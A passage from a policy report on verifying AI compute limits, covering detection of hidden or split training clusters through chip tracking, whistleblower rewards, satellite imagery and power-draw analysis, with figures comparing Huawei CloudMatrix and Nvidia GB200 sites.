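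None of the proposed solutions to the problem of divided clusters is complete. The memory limit forces each unregistered site to hold a smaller model or share one with other sites. Rahman estimates that the limit would require about five times as many sites for a model of equal quality and raise the cost of a run of 10^25 operations by about half. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that such a limit might be sufficient, and that if it isn't, governments could lower the cluster size at which owners must register. Lowering that threshold would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

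Monitoring internet traffic looks much less promising. Operators can disguise the pattern, and each cloud company sees only its own part of a divided run. Rahman recommends tracking the chips themselves, ideally with chips that can prove their location. In one design, a chip answers a coded challenge from a server at a known place, and the delay in its reply sets a maximum distance between them, because no signal travels faster than light. Current chips lack this feature, and most could not have it added later. The same is true of the proposed built-in limits on linking chips.

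Workers may be the best source of information. An organisation with hundreds of sites needs many more of them than one with a single data center, and any of them could report it. Rahman points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty, and to a bill the Senate has passed that would offer similar rewards for reporting chip export violations. Such rewards would help little against a secret government program in another country.

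### Whether weaker chips make a system easier to find

Weak chips also help the regulator, because a system built from them needs more chips, power and floor space for the same capacity, all of which are difficult to hide. To reach 10,000 H100-equivalents by TPP, an operator would need 33 CloudMatrix systems, which fill 528 racks and draw 18.4 megawatts. With Nvidia's GB200, it would need 55 racks and 8 megawatts. Cooling and other building equipment would add to both power figures.

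That difference spans the level at which satellite detection seems to become reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten put that level at about 10 megawatts, which they treat as 10,000 H100-equivalents. The table shows their description of a site at each power level and adds the capacity that power would support with each system.

| Power | CloudMatrix (H100-equivalents) | GB200 (H100-equivalents) | What shows from outside |
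|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 5,400 | 12,500 | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for the building's size |
| 1 MW | 540 | 1,250 | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 kW | 54 | 125 | Nothing distinctive; the site fits in a 12-metre container |

The cooling equipment at a 10-megawatt site reveals it, because such equipment is unusual on a building that small. The building covers only about 2,000 square metres, and in the United States only 3 percent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

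The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is limited. It comes mainly from Joshua Clymer's software, which searches satellite images for data centers. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four sites below that level, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may well do better with sharper images and other sources.

Electricity records can help identify data centers, which draw steady power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters and large hospitals also draw power around the clock. There are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts, so a search by power alone produces a long list of candidates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often such a search would mistake other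 work for AI training. It also cites the training of BLOOM, a 2022 language model, as a large run that used little power, averaging 150 kilowatts.

Power draw is a poor guide to a site's computing capacity unless inspectors know which chips the site uses. A site whose computers draw 20 megawatts could hold 10,800 H100-equivalents of Huawei's CloudMatrix or 25,000 of Nvidia's GB200. An inspector who assumed a Huawei site used Nvidia hardware would overstate its capacity by a factor of 2.3, and one who assumed an Nvidia site used Huawei hardware would miss more than half of its capacity.

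Researchers outside government can already find and measure large Ascend sites. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page gave an estimate that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. But nobody appears to have hidden this site. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders could not rule out the existence of a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government tried to conceal it.

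Koopmanschap and Barten also tried to estimate the maximum size of a hidden cluster. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in its data to the companies that own them. They think further work could account for many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would still leave about a million chips with no known owner. A cluster that used even a tenth of those million chips would probably be large enough to find, but the same chips split into small groups would not be.

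The extra power that weak chips need helps inspectors detect them only when an operator puts many in one place. Twenty Ascend 910Cs, the most the draft treaty's computing limit allows, draw about 29 kilowatts as part of a CloudMatrix, far too little to detect from outside. To find clusters just above the limit, inspectors would have to rely on sales records, unannounced visits and informants.
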